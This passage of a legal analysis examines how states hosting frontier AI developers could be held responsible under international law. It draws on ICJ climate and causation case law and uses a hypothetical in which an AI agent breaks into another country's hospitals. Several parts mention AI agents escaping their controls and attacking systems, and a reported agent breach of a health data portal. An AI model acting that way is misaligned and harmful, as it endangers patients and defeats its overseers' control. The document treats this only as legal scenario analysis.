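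The plans became a little more specific in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

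The channel also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement, so it has promised to pass on warnings that developers don't have to give it. The channel does not help countries in D's position. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, but an arrangement between the United States and China gives Australia no right to a warning.

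Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control. This is real co-operation on a serious danger, but it concerns armies rather than commercial developers. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on safety, whereas the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described pledges of greater co-operation on AI but no major breakthrough. D's lawyers should not rely on the guardrails unless one of the governments publishes them.

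In September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times reported that he was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A state can decline to slow down without refusing to co-operate, since due diligence does not prescribe a speed. But the remark undermines any later plea that rivals left the United States no choice. That plea implies that the United States would have been more careful if China had been, and Trump attached no such condition.

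The United States also tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. The restrictions do not breach the duty to co-operate. In climate law, co-operation includes transferring technology, but sending more chips to a rival in an AI race could increase the danger, so sharing methods for testing models is probably a better equivalent. But the restrictions show that the United States can affect how fast its main competitor moves, so it could not easily claim that it can only react to China's progress.

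Some developers have asked for coordination. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global co-operation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. These private statements do not count as co-operation by the United States, but they make it harder for the US government to argue that American developers would never have accepted a common limit. An agreement among developers to slow down may also breach competition law, so the government has a role even if the firms are willing.

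Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA. If he is right, the two governments can fairly answer the accusation that they refuse to co-operate by pointing out that they have opened talks at the highest level and that good faith does not guarantee a result. That answer will become less convincing if the talks continue for years without a proposal for any common limit, particularly as models become more dangerous.

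In the invented case, B would need at least this much to support its argument about competition. If it never approached A, a judge has no reason to believe that joint restraint was impossible, and B is left with rules it chose not to enforce. A's position is worse because its repeal created the pressure B complains of. C can say that it had little influence over A or B, but it did not need their permission to ask its own developer for test results. D could therefore have a good case that all three broke their duties, and must decide whether to bring claims against all of them or only one.

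## Bringing claims against several states

In 2025 the International Court of Justice held that an injured state may bring a claim against each wrongdoing state separately, so D could sue B alone, even if A and C had been just as careless. Finding a court that can hear the claim is much harder. An international court can rule against a state only with that state's consent, and neither the United States nor China has given the International Court of Justice general consent.

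### The objection that there are too many states

During the climate proceedings, some participants argued that the law of state responsibility could hardly work when many states had caused a harm and many had suffered it. According to the International Court of Justice's summary in paragraph 426, they argued that emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful in itself, and that the number of responsible and injured states makes attribution difficult, if not impossible. Other participants saw no difficulty, arguing that a judge could examine one state's laws, policies and regulatory failures to decide whether it had breached its duty.

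Tigre and three co-authors list the states that raised common objections to responsibility for climate harm, in *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (edited by Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir, 2025). The list includes the United States, China and the United Kingdom, which all host leading AI developers, so D should expect the same objections.

Part of the disagreement came from the word "attribution". Climate scientists use it for measuring how much each of several causes contributed to an event, while lawyers use it for deciding whether conduct counts as a state's own. A large number of polluters makes the scientific measurement harder but doesn't affect the legal question, because B's failure to enforce its rules is B's own conduct however many other states are also careless.

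Some participants had also stressed that the harm builds up over time through the conduct of many states. The court replied in paragraph 429 that it is scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. States have had to report on their emissions since they adopted the UN climate convention, and researchers publish figures for individual countries. D has nothing comparable. Host states file no inventory of the danger their developers create, and it is unclear what unit they would measure it in. The number of operations used in training reflects a model's size more than its danger, and a count of accidents would leave out near misses.

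The court's main answer helps D because it does not rely on measurement. In paragraph 430 the court acknowledged that having many contributors may make it harder to determine whether, and how far, one state's breach caused harm. But it held that the existing rules can deal with several responsible states, and that a claimant may invoke the responsibility of one without invoking that of the others. It relied on its 2022 judgment on the compensation Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for damage in a war with many participants. The court described its remarks in that judgment as "of general import", which also helps D because it means the rule was not made for climate change.

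A fishing state on the shared lake could therefore sue only one of the ten polluting states. The defendant could not defeat the claim by arguing that it was unfair to single it out. The fishing state can choose whom to sue on practical grounds, such as which government left the best evidence or has accepted a court's jurisdiction. Whether the chosen state must pay for the whole loss or only a share of it is a separate question.

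### One wrongful act or several

In paragraph 431 the court dealt with separate wrongful acts by several states that damage the same thing, and with a single wrongful act for which several states are responsible. In the second situation, a claimant may invoke the responsibility of each state for that act, a rule the court took from Article 47 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.

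Article 47 covers only a single shared act. In its commentary, the Commission gave the example of states that act through a common organ, such as a joint authority that manages a boundary river. If the authority poisons the river, each state is responsible for the act. The article also prevents a victim from recovering more than its loss by claiming compensation from one state after another.

The Commission treated separate discharges into a river differently, with each state responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations. The commentary also discusses the *Corfu Channel* case, in which mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The United Kingdom won its case against Albania even though Yugoslavia was not a party.

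A, B and C committed separate acts. A's legislature repealed a rule, B's officials did not enforce theirs, and C never made one. In version 2 of the invented case, these three failures may have contributed to one loss, but D must still prove each failure with separate evidence. The competition between the states makes it even harder to say that they acted together.

The three states' position would change if they had set up a joint licensing office that approved a dangerous agent without reading the test results. The approval would be a single wrongful act of all three states. D could hold C responsible for it without showing what C's own officials had done, and C's lack of resources would help it less, because the office had the means to read the results. A joint government project to train one model would raise the same issue. The case of a secret agreement not to enforce testing is less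 clear, because each government would still carry it out by failing to enforce testing on its own developers.

A state can also be responsible for helping another state to break the law. Under Article 16, the helper must know the circumstances of the wrongful act, and the act would also have to be wrongful if the helper committed it. The court accepted in its 2007 genocide judgment that this rule reflects custom, and said that complicity requires some positive action to provide help. A's repeal put pressure on B but did not help B to do anything.

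Even real assistance may fall outside the rule. Suppose A sells advanced chips to developers in B, knowing that nobody inspects those developers. The chips help the developers train models, but they don't help B commit its wrongful act, which is failing to supervise. D would have a better argument if A's regulator had received reports of accidents at B's developers and agreed to keep the reports secret so that B could avoid acting. A would then be responsible for its help, and B would remain responsible for failing to supervise.

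Some scholars think these categories are too narrow. In 2020 a group led by André Nollkaemper published the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, which start from the injury instead of the act. Under these principles, states share responsibility if they commit one or more wrongful acts that contribute to an indivisible injury. In version 2, A, B and C would share responsibility even though they never acted together, because no expert can divide D's loss among them.

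The principles are an academic proposal and do not bind states. When the International Court of Justice discussed multiple responsible states, it did not cite them or use their concept of an indivisible injury. D can sue each host state without relying on the principles, so their main practical effect would be on compensation.

### The questions the court postponed

In *State Responsibility and the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Niklas Reetz welcomes the court's conclusion but complains that it avoided the "thornier details", such as how to allocate responsibility among several states. In paragraph 432, the court left the factual questions about attribution and apportionment to be resolved case by case. Reetz concedes that this was to some extent inevitable, because nobody had asked the court to judge a particular state. That seems right, since the judges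 had no defendant's laws and inspection records to examine. But a government deciding whether to sue still has to guess how a later court would resolve these questions.

Judge Nolte disputed how useful the emissions figures are. According to the ICJ's (2025) summaries of the separate opinions, he observed that natural science may identify each state's contribution to the gases in the atmosphere but cannot determine wrongfulness. Suppose a state emitted 100 tonnes, and a diligent government in its position would have allowed 70. Only 30 tonnes would then result from the breach, but no instrument can measure the 70. The court did not really contradict him, since it had itself said that emissions are not wrongful in themselves, but it never explained how to get from a state's total emissions to the part that results from a breach.

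The same difficulty would arise with AI, because a carefully regulated developer can still have an accident. D would have to separate the danger that would have remained under diligent regulation from the danger that B's neglect added. But this matters more for how much D can recover than for whether B broke its duty.

Nolte also thought that the duty could not have applied to greenhouse gases until the second half of the 1980s, when a general understanding of their risks emerged. On that view, a large part of historical emissions would fall outside any claim. If a court took the same approach to AI, D might date the general understanding to the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. A late starting date would weaken D's claim less than it weakens the small islands' claims, because the agents D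 complains about are recent.

Judge Yusuf complained that the court had answered too abstractly. The General Assembly had asked about states that caused significant harm and about the small islands and other states that suffer most from it. The court instead described the consequences for any state that breaches a duty towards any other. Yusuf compared this with Anatole France's remark that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

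Courtoy agrees in *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague* that the court depoliticised the request. Papadaki (2026) also doubts that the court's reading of question (b) followed the Assembly's wording and intent. The court said that specially affected states have in principle the same remedies as other injured states, and that any special protection must come from the primary rules. Vice-President Sebutinde also thought the court had neglected vulnerable states, but she would have left attribution and causation entirely to disputes between particular states.

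Yusuf has a good point about what the Assembly wanted to know, but the abstract answer is probably more useful for D. An AI host state could easily have distinguished its own case from a ruling based on large historical emitters and islands threatened by rising seas, but the rule in paragraphs 430 and 431 depends on neither.

### When an absent state blocks the case

Although D may choose its defendant, a court must sometimes refuse to hear a case because it would have to judge a state that is not a party. The rule comes from the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954. In 1943 German forces took gold from Rome that belonged to Albania's national bank. After the war, France, the United Kingdom and the United States controlled the gold. Italy claimed it as compensation for Albania's seizure of the bank, in which Italy had an interest. The court refused to decide the claim because it would first have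 had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to the proceedings.

Host states might try to use this rule against any claim about a race. B would argue that a court cannot assess B's conduct without also assessing A's, and that A has not consented. Australia made a similar argument in 1991. It had administered the Pacific island of Nauru with New Zealand and the United Kingdom under a UN trusteeship. After independence, Nauru sued Australia alone over land that phosphate mining had ruined. Australia objected that the three states had formed a single administering authority, so a judgment on one would also be a judgment on the other two.

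The court rejected the objection in 1992. It accepted that a ruling against Australia might have implications for the other two states, but it could decide whether Australia was responsible without first deciding whether they were. Nauru's case was harder than D's would be, because Australia had been part of a joint authority with the absent states. In D's case, a court can find that B never enforced its rules without ruling on A's conduct.

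In paragraph 431 of the climate opinion, the court confirmed that each state is responsible for its own act, which makes the *Monetary Gold* rule harder to invoke. Tigre and her co-authors go further and say that the paragraph "dismissed" the *Monetary Gold* argument. This is an overstatement, because the court did not mention *Monetary Gold* there, and the rule protects states that have not consented to a case, whereas an advisory opinion requires no state's consent.

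The rule could still defeat some of D's arguments. If D accused A of helping B to break the law, the court would first have to find that B had broken it, so D could not bring this claim against A unless B had also accepted the court's jurisdiction. The Commission recognised this difficulty in its commentary on Article 16. In its argument about race pressure, D can allege as a fact that A's repeal led developers in B to cut their testing, but for the same reason it should not ask the court to hold that B acted unlawfully by allowing this.

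D cannot avoid the rule by stressing how important the duty is. In 1991 Portugal sued Australia over its treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. In 1995 the court agreed that the right of peoples to self-determination creates obligations towards all states. But it declined to decide the case, because it would have had to rule on whether Indonesia, which was not a party, had acted lawfully.

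### Claims by states that have lost nothing

The law gives some rights to states that have suffered no injury. The International Court of Justice held in paragraph 440 of its climate advisory opinion that the duties to protect the climate system from emissions, including the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, are obligations *erga omnes*. A state owes such obligations to the international community as a whole, and the court concluded from Article 48 of the responsibility articles that any state may invoke a breach of them.

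An uninjured state has fewer remedies than an injured one. Under paragraph 443, it may demand that the state in breach stop the wrongful conduct and give assurances and guarantees of non-repetition. It may also claim reparation on behalf of the injured state or other beneficiaries of the duty, but not for itself. When the Commission drafted this part of Article 48 in 2001, it acknowledged that allowing claims on others' behalf went somewhat beyond settled law, but the court adopted the rule without expressing doubt.

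Injured states under Article 42 include those to which another state individually owed the duty it breached, and those specially affected by the breach of a collective duty. The Commission's commentary gives the example of pollution on the high seas that washes up on one country's beaches. Yusuf wanted the court to examine whether small islands qualify as injured states because of climate change. D would easily qualify in either version of the invented case, because the loss fell on its own territory and people.

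Suppose state E is far from D and has lost nothing. If A's duty were *erga omnes*, E could demand that A bring its regulation up to the required standard, even before an accident. The duty to stop a continuing breach does not depend on harm, so E would not have to trace any damage to A. This might be the most valuable legal claim against an AI race, since compensation is worth little after a large enough catastrophe.

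As a remedy, a state may have to revoke "all administrative, legislative and other measures" that constitute its wrongful act (paragraph 447) and use all means at its disposal to reduce emissions so far as its obligations require (paragraph 448). A court applying this to A could declare the repeal unlawful, but it would probably not order A to restore the old rule word for word, because A may meet its duty by another method. B would have to start enforcing the rules it already has. To guarantee that the breach will not recur, a state might set up a permanent inspectorate with its own budget.

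### Whether host states owe AI duties to everyone

The court reasoned that the climate duties are *erga omnes* because all states have a common interest in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". AI models are mostly private property on private computers, not commons, and a state that wants to deny E any standing would make this its first argument.

However, the court's reasoning on climate may not be the only way to establish an erga omnes obligation. Jackson and Paddeu (2026) explain in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* that the method for identifying these obligations remains somewhat uncertain. Besides a common interest, the court has considered the importance of the rights an obligation protects, whether states could perform it towards one another in pairs, and whether other states could enforce it without erga omnes status.

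The point about performance in pairs supports E. When a host state makes a developer test a model for dangerous behaviour, the test protects every country the model could reach, so the state cannot protect D this way and leave E unprotected. The same is true of halting a dangerous training run. An ordinary trade concession is different, because a state can grant it to one partner and refuse it to another.

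The importance of the rights also helps the argument, at least for threats to life. When the court introduced the concept of obligations owed to all states in its 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, it included the basic rights of the human person among their sources. But its examples were aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. A government's failure to inspect a software company is very different from these, even if the company's product later kills someone.

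A host state could object that the argument covers far too much. Safety rules for aircraft and medicines also protect people in many countries, and if every such rule created an obligation towards the whole world, any government could complain about any other's safety inspections. The wording of the climate opinion does not require so wide a result, because the court tied its finding to protecting the climate system from emissions. Reetz calls even this characterisation "rather sweeping", though he finds it convincingly justified.

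A duty to prevent catastrophes that could strike any country might be *erga omnes* (owed to all states), because all states have an interest in it and they cannot perform it pair by pair. A duty to stop an agent from breaking into one hospital looks like an ordinary obligation to the country where the hospital is. Most of the incidents that D could prove today resemble the hospital case, so a state that was not injured cannot assume it has a claim.

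A treaty would make this much easier. States can owe treaty obligations to all other parties (*erga omnes partes*), and the court has identified such obligations from a treaty's object and purpose. Jackson and Paddeu list recent cases, such as The Gambia's against Myanmar, in which states relied on the common interest in the conventions against genocide and torture. Only one, Nicaragua's case against Germany, also relied on obligations under customary law. Jackson and Paddeu suggest that states probably relied mainly on treaties because those treaties have clauses that give the court jurisdiction.

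### Finding a court

*Erga omnes* status gives a state a legal interest in a duty, but it does not give a court power over the defendant. Reetz calls jurisdiction "the elephant in the room". A state can accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction through a general declaration made in advance under the optional clause, through a treaty that covers the dispute, or by agreeing to one particular case.

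Reetz names Australia, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom among the high-emitting states that have made general declarations. The most important AI host states have none in force. The United States ended its acceptance in the 1980s after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. The People's Republic of China has never made a declaration, and in 1972 it disowned the previous Chinese government's. France, where Mistral is based, withdrew its declaration in 1974. Neither the United States nor China has joined an AI treaty that would let D sue it before the court.

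The United Kingdom is therefore the most exposed of these states, but its declaration has large exceptions. One excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth, such as Vanuatu, Tuvalu and Saint Lucia. If D were one of these members, it could not use the declaration.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands brought claims very similar to D's against nine nuclear-armed states, alleging that they had failed to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The other six, including the United States and China, did not consent, so those applications never became cases. In 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases because the Marshall Islands had not shown that a dispute existed before it sued. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

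D can avoid that last mistake by sending each host government a written complaint that states which duty it has broken, and waiting for a reply. Judge Tomka raised another problem in the British case that is harder to avoid. He thought the court could not properly examine whether one state had pursued disarmament negotiations when the other nuclear powers were absent. If D complained that B had refused to negotiate a limit on AI, B would make the same objection about A's absence. A complaint that B did not inspect its own developers avoids this problem, which is another reason to put failures of regulation at the centre of the case.

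Governments can also react to such cases by narrowing their consent. In 2017 the United Kingdom changed its declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers had also consented and joined the case. A host state might add a similar exception for AI as soon as a claim looked likely, so D would need to file before the change took effect.

If no court has jurisdiction, D could consider countermeasures, which Reetz mentions as an option that the court did not discuss. D might suspend a commercial treaty obligation that it owes to A until A resumes testing. It must first call on A to comply, and the measure must be proportionate to the injury. D may take countermeasures only against a state that has itself broken a duty, so it would need separate grounds for acting against B or C. If a tribunal later decides that A was diligent, D will have broken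 the law by suspending the obligation. A small country that depends on A's software would probably also suffer more from countermeasures than A would.

Judge Bhandari proposed that the General Assembly set up claims commissions for climate losses and that the United Nations create a dedicated fund. A similar commission for AI accidents could examine many claims without a separate lawsuit against each host state. But the Assembly cannot force those states to pay compensation, so the commission would need them to co-operate and provide money.

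### An advisory opinion on AI

States that cannot sue the United States or China could still ask the International Court of Justice, through the UN General Assembly, what the law requires. Article 96 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to request an advisory opinion on any legal question, and no host state can veto the request. In 1994 the Assembly requested the opinion on nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, even though the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France voted against it.

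The climate request had much wider support. According to Courtoy, law students at the University of the South Pacific started the campaign, and Vanuatu's government built a core group of 18 states before submitting the draft resolution. A campaign on AI could follow the same steps, but it would probably meet earlier and better-organised opposition, and it would have nothing like the IPCC's reports to rely on.

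Regional courts are a possible alternative. According to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026), a request for an advisory opinion on climate change was pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in August 2026. The Pan African Lawyers Union made the request, so a government need not initiate one. But an opinion from that court would concern the duties of African states, and few frontier AI developers work in Africa.

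The wording of a request would matter a great deal. Yusuf's criticism suggests that a broad question about legal consequences will receive a broad answer. D and its allies could ask whether the customary duty to prevent significant harm covers damage that has no physical cause, whether it applies when the systems of several developers cause harm only in combination, and whether host states owe that duty to all states. The judges could answer these questions of law without finding that any particular model is dangerous.

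Asking for an opinion also carries a risk. Without one, D can argue that the climate reasoning extends to AI, and its opponents have no ruling on AI to cite against it. If the court said that the duty covers only the environment, D would lose that argument everywhere. The judges might also disagree. Courtoy notes that the climate opinion was only the fifth of the court's 29 to be unanimous. In the nuclear weapons opinion, the court gave no definite answer to the most difficult question, whether such weapons may lawfully be used in extreme self-defence.

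Even a favourable opinion might not influence the United States. *United Nations passes strong climate resolution* reports that when the General Assembly debated a later climate resolution, the American representative rejected giving the court's climate opinion any legal or operational weight. Saudi Arabia objected that an advisory opinion could not be used to create new duties. But a favourable opinion on AI would help claimants before any court that does have jurisdiction, and it would give officials inside a host government a reason to ask for better rules. It would not award D any money, because D would first have to prove that a host state's failure caused its loss.

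## Proving that a state's failure caused the damage

Under paragraph 433 of the climate opinion, D can establish a breach without proving that the breach caused any harm, but D must prove causation to obtain reparation. Proving causation is probably the hardest part of D's case, because D must show what would have happened if a foreign government had regulated properly, and most of the evidence is in the files of foreign companies.

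### The test for climate damage

A state may owe reparation even though other causes contributed to the damage, but the claimant must still prove the link between the state's failure and the damage. In the climate proceedings, the International Court of Justice was not convinced by participants who argued that causation was impossible to prove because the causes of climate change are so diffuse, or by others who asked it to presume causation.

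The claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The court took this test from its earlier judgments and did not create a special one for climate change. It said in paragraph 436 that the nexus required may vary with the rule the state broke and the nature and extent of the injury. In its view, this makes the test "flexible enough" for climate claims.

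Paragraph 437 divides the proof into two steps. For example, an island that loses its harbour in a flood must first show that the flood resulted from human-caused climate change, and then show how far a particular state or group of states is responsible for the damage.

Science can often establish the first step. The court cited the IPCC's 2023 report, which clearly links human influence on the climate to observed increases in heatwaves, flooding and drought. Foster points out that this evidence is general and concerns only the increases. The island would still need a study of its own flood.

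The second step depends on the facts of each claim. The island must separate a state's unlawful emissions from the rest, which is the difficulty Judge Nolte identified. The court conceded in paragraph 438 that the link is more tenuous than for a local source of pollution, though not impossible to prove.

### What diligence would have changed

To decide whether a state's failure to act caused damage, a judge has to imagine the missing action and then work out how everyone else would have responded to it. When a state's soldiers burn down a village, the judge can instead ask what would have happened without the soldiers.

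Sometimes it is easy to prove that a state's failure caused the damage. In the *Corfu Channel* case, a warning from Albania would very probably have prevented the damage, because a British captain who had heard of the mines would have stopped. The court ordered Albania to pay compensation.

Causation was much harder to prove for the genocide at Srebrenica. The ICJ (2007) found that Serbia had significant means of influencing the Bosnian Serb leaders and had plainly not used them. But it refused to award compensation, which would have required it to conclude "with a sufficient degree of certainty" that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty (para. 462). Nobody had shown that Serbia's influence would have been enough. The court instead declared that Serbia had broken its duty, and considered that declaration appropriate satisfaction for Bosnia.

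Bosnia had based its compensation claim on the assumption that the court would hold Serbia responsible for the genocide itself, not just for failing to prevent it, so it may have had less reason to collect evidence about what Serbian pressure could have achieved. D knows from the start that its case is about failures to prevent, so it should collect evidence about what prevention could have achieved.

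The 2007 test is hard to meet for any claimant whose evidence is only probabilities. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 releases of a certain kind of AI system end in an accident without enforcement of the safety rules, and 40 do with it. Enforcement would have prevented 60 of the 100 accidents. If D suffered one of those 100 and knows nothing more about it, there is a 60% chance that enforcement would have prevented it. The court gave no figure for a "sufficient degree of certainty", so D cannot know whether 60% would be enough.

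### How far the court has relaxed the test

Uganda invoked paragraph 462 of the 2007 judgment in its dispute with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda's army had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri, where rebel groups attacked civilians. Uganda argued that the Congo had to prove that proper vigilance would have prevented the rebels' attacks. The ICJ (2022) refused to apply the 2007 judgment by analogy. It recalled the limits of that judgment and said the facts were not comparable because Uganda was an occupying power.

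The court then reversed the burden of proof for Ituri. Uganda had to show that its failures as an occupier had not caused a particular injury, or it could owe reparation. *Separate opinion of Judge Yusuf* objected that this required Uganda to prove a "double negative fact", namely that its failure to act had not caused the injury.

D should expect the ordinary burden of proof to apply to a claim against a host state in peacetime. It could argue that the burden should be reversed because a government controls its own territory at least as fully as an occupier controls someone else's. But the court based the reversal in Ituri on the occupier's duty of vigilance, and outside Ituri it left the burden on the Congo. In 2025 it also said that causation cannot be presumed.

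The 2022 judgment still helps D because it weakens paragraph 462 as a general precedent, and the wording of the climate opinion weakens it too. In paragraph 462, the phrase "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" is followed by a requirement to prove that diligence would have averted the harm. In paragraphs 433 to 438 of the climate opinion, the court quoted the phrase from later judgments and did not repeat that requirement.

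Commentators disagree about how much this changed. Auz, in *The Legal Consequences of Climate Harm*, thinks the court adapted its approach to climate change, and that improving science may allow future claimants to satisfy the two steps. The American Society of International Law also describes the standard as flexible. Harrison is more cautious in *The International Court of Justice's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*. He considers the court progressive on states' duties but "more conservative" on responsibility, and expects claimants to face significant challenges. Sourgens, an energy lawyer at Tulane University, stresses that the court acknowledged "thorny issues of proof".

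Foster takes a position between these. She thinks a claimant could show a "core" causal connection between some states' conduct and more destructive weather, but that this might support only an approximate award. In her view, it might be prudent to expect no more than such an award or a declaration.

The cautious readers are closer to what the court wrote. It said that the existing standard is capable of being applied to climate change, but did not say that it had lowered the standard. Still, the same test can produce a better result for a climate claimant than it did for Bosnia. Emissions cuts that would have made a flood slightly lower would have prevented part of the damage, and a court can ask how large that part is. The damage from an AI agent's attack on a hospital may not be divisible in this way, because the agent either gets in or does not. D would then be in much the same position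 as Bosnia.

Auz also suggests that a flexible view of causation might save cases like *Lliuya v. RWE*, a Peruvian farmer's claim against a German energy company. That seems doubtful for *Lliuya* itself, because the German court dismissed it in 2025 after finding the flood risk to the farmer's house too low. His suggestion is more plausible for the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which recommends scientific presumptions where direct proof is difficult. If people in D could bring a human rights claim there, they might find causation easier to prove than D's government would in The Hague.

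### Three links in an AI case

To meet the AI equivalent of the court's two steps, D must trace the event to an AI system, the system to a developer, and the developer's conduct to a state's regulatory failure.

To prove the first link, D would rely on computer forensics instead of climate science. Investigators would compare the intruder's activity on D's network with records from where the agent was running. They would also have to rule out a human attacker who used the system as a tool or disguised an ordinary attack as an agent's. Each event needs its own investigation because there is no general finding to build on, like the IPCC's on heatwaves. With good logs, however, investigators could trace an event to a system far more precisely than anyone can trace a flood to a power station.

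Tran argues that the opacity of AI systems and the number of firms involved in building them undermine the law's assumption of linear causation. Opacity may matter less to D than this suggests, because D needs to show that an agent attacked a hospital and that proper regulation would have prevented the attack, but doesn't need to explain why the agent did it.

The number of firms involved is a bigger obstacle to proving the second link. Tran gives the example of a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. The company's liability for bad advice is relatively clear, but the developer's is unsettled. If the company had also removed the model's safeguards, the United States would say that the company caused the harm, and D would need evidence that the original model was already dangerous. If the company was based in D, the United States would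 add that D's own regulator should have stopped it.

The problem of omissions returns at the third link. Suppose B required developers to test whether an agent could escape its controls, but never enforced the rule. D must prove that an inspector would have made the developer run the test, that the test would have revealed the danger, and that someone would then have fixed the agent or stopped its release. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 70% and 80%, each assuming the previous step succeeded, the chance of all three is only about 50%, even though each step is likely.

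D may be able to test what would have happened, which Bosnia could not do for the events of July 1995. If the developer kept the version of the model that caused the harm, experts can run the missing test on it. If the agent escapes at the first attempt, the 70% becomes close to certainty. B would reply that the model might have behaved differently under the test conditions of the time, and that the experts knew what to look for. The court is also cautious about evidence that a party prepares specially for a case, so D should propose a jointly appointed expert and use the test that B's rule described.

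Causation may be even easier to prove for a failure to warn. If B knew that an agent was out of control and told nobody, D can use its own emergency plans to show that it would have disconnected its hospitals if warned. D would then hold most of the evidence about what would have happened, so the case resembles *Corfu Channel* more than Srebrenica.

### Competitive pressure as a cause

A's repeal may have pushed the developer in B into cutting its tests, but the developer still made its own decision before anything went wrong.

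The Congo faced a similar problem with rebel groups outside Ituri. It argued that Uganda should pay for any damage that would not have happened without Uganda's unlawful conduct, even if others' actions intervened, and that Uganda could have foreseen the damage. Uganda replied that this was too loose. The ICJ held that for rebels whom Uganda had unlawfully supported, it would ask whether the support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of each injury, so the rebels' own choices did not automatically free Uganda from liability.

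D can rely on that point, but the rest of the comparison favours A. Uganda had trained and supported an armed group, whereas A gave B's developer nothing. The court also refused reparation for damage by groups that Uganda did not control and over which it had not breached a duty of vigilance. A's duty is to supervise the developers in its own territory, and it had no authority over the one that harmed D. D would have to argue that A's failure to supervise its own developers foreseeably led another country's developer to cause harm, and that link is far from direct.

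Compensation is especially hard to win for harm that passes through a market. The court also rejected the Congo's claim for damage to its economy as a whole. According to *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2023), a case note published for the American Society of International Law, the judgment suggests that future claimants will struggle to recover compensation for macroeconomic harm. D's physical loss is easier to identify than a fall in national income, but D's argument against A also depends on how businesses respond to competition.

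The argument may have a chance in some cases. In its commentary on Article 31 of the responsibility articles, the International Law Commission mentions foreseeability as one criterion for deciding whether an injury is too remote, and adds that it may matter whether the state caused the harm deliberately. If A's ministers repealed the rule expecting foreign developers to abandon their tests, and the developer in B did so within days, a judge might take D's claim seriously, but D would need unusually good evidence.

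### Evidence of race pressure

Several kinds of record could show that competition changed what a developer did:

- Release decisions. Board papers might show that the developer had planned eight weeks of testing and reduced it to two after a rival in A announced a launch date. An unchanged schedule would be strong evidence against D.
- Internal messages. Employees may have discussed the rival by name, or objected that the model was not ready. D should look for the reasons people gave at the time, because executives have every incentive to blame competition later.
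- Test and training logs. These show which tests ran, on which version of the model, and whether anyone released it despite a failure. They can prove that the developer cut corners but rarely why.
- Comparisons between developers. Suppose firms that compete directly with A's developers cut their average testing time from ten weeks to four after the repeal, while similar firms in other markets cut theirs from ten to nine. The difference suggests that competition accounts for about five weeks, though it doesn't prove why one particular firm acted as it did.
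- Government papers. A's officials may have predicted that other countries' developers would follow. B's may have recorded that they stopped inspections because of A.

In 2022 the court repeated that it prefers evidence produced at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge, and that it gives particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's representative acknowledges unfavourable facts. It would therefore give more weight to a memorandum in which A's officials predicted the effect of the repeal than to a later economic model.

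The documents may be hard to get. Under Article 49 of its Statute, the International Court of Justice can ask a state to produce documents, but if the state refuses, the Court can only formally note the refusal. The Court has said that it will apply the burden of proof flexibly where the respondent is better placed to establish certain facts. It has also said that a state unable to obtain direct proof may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. But it will not presume that missing evidence would have supported the claimant. D may do better if hospitals and patients first sue the developer in a national court that can order it to disclose its messages. D should also ask at once for the logs and the exact version of the model, since the developer might otherwise delete both as part of its normal business.

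### Tracing the loss in version 1

In version 1, investigators have traced D's loss to one system and its developer in B, so D's claim against B is weakest on whether enforcement would have prevented the accident. D should base its claim on the most specific failure it can find. If B's rules required a particular test and the developer skipped it, D can try to have the test run now. If D complains only that B employed too few inspectors, it has to guess which developer additional inspectors would have visited and what they would have noticed.

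If B argues again that a careless developer in A would have harmed D anyway, the argument is weaker here than it may seem. In 2007 the court asked whether diligence would have averted the genocide at Srebrenica, not whether Bosnia would have been safe from every other atrocity. If enforcement would have stopped B's agent from entering D's hospitals, the possibility of a different accident on another day should not defeat D's claim. B would need evidence that the same loss would have occurred even with enforcement.

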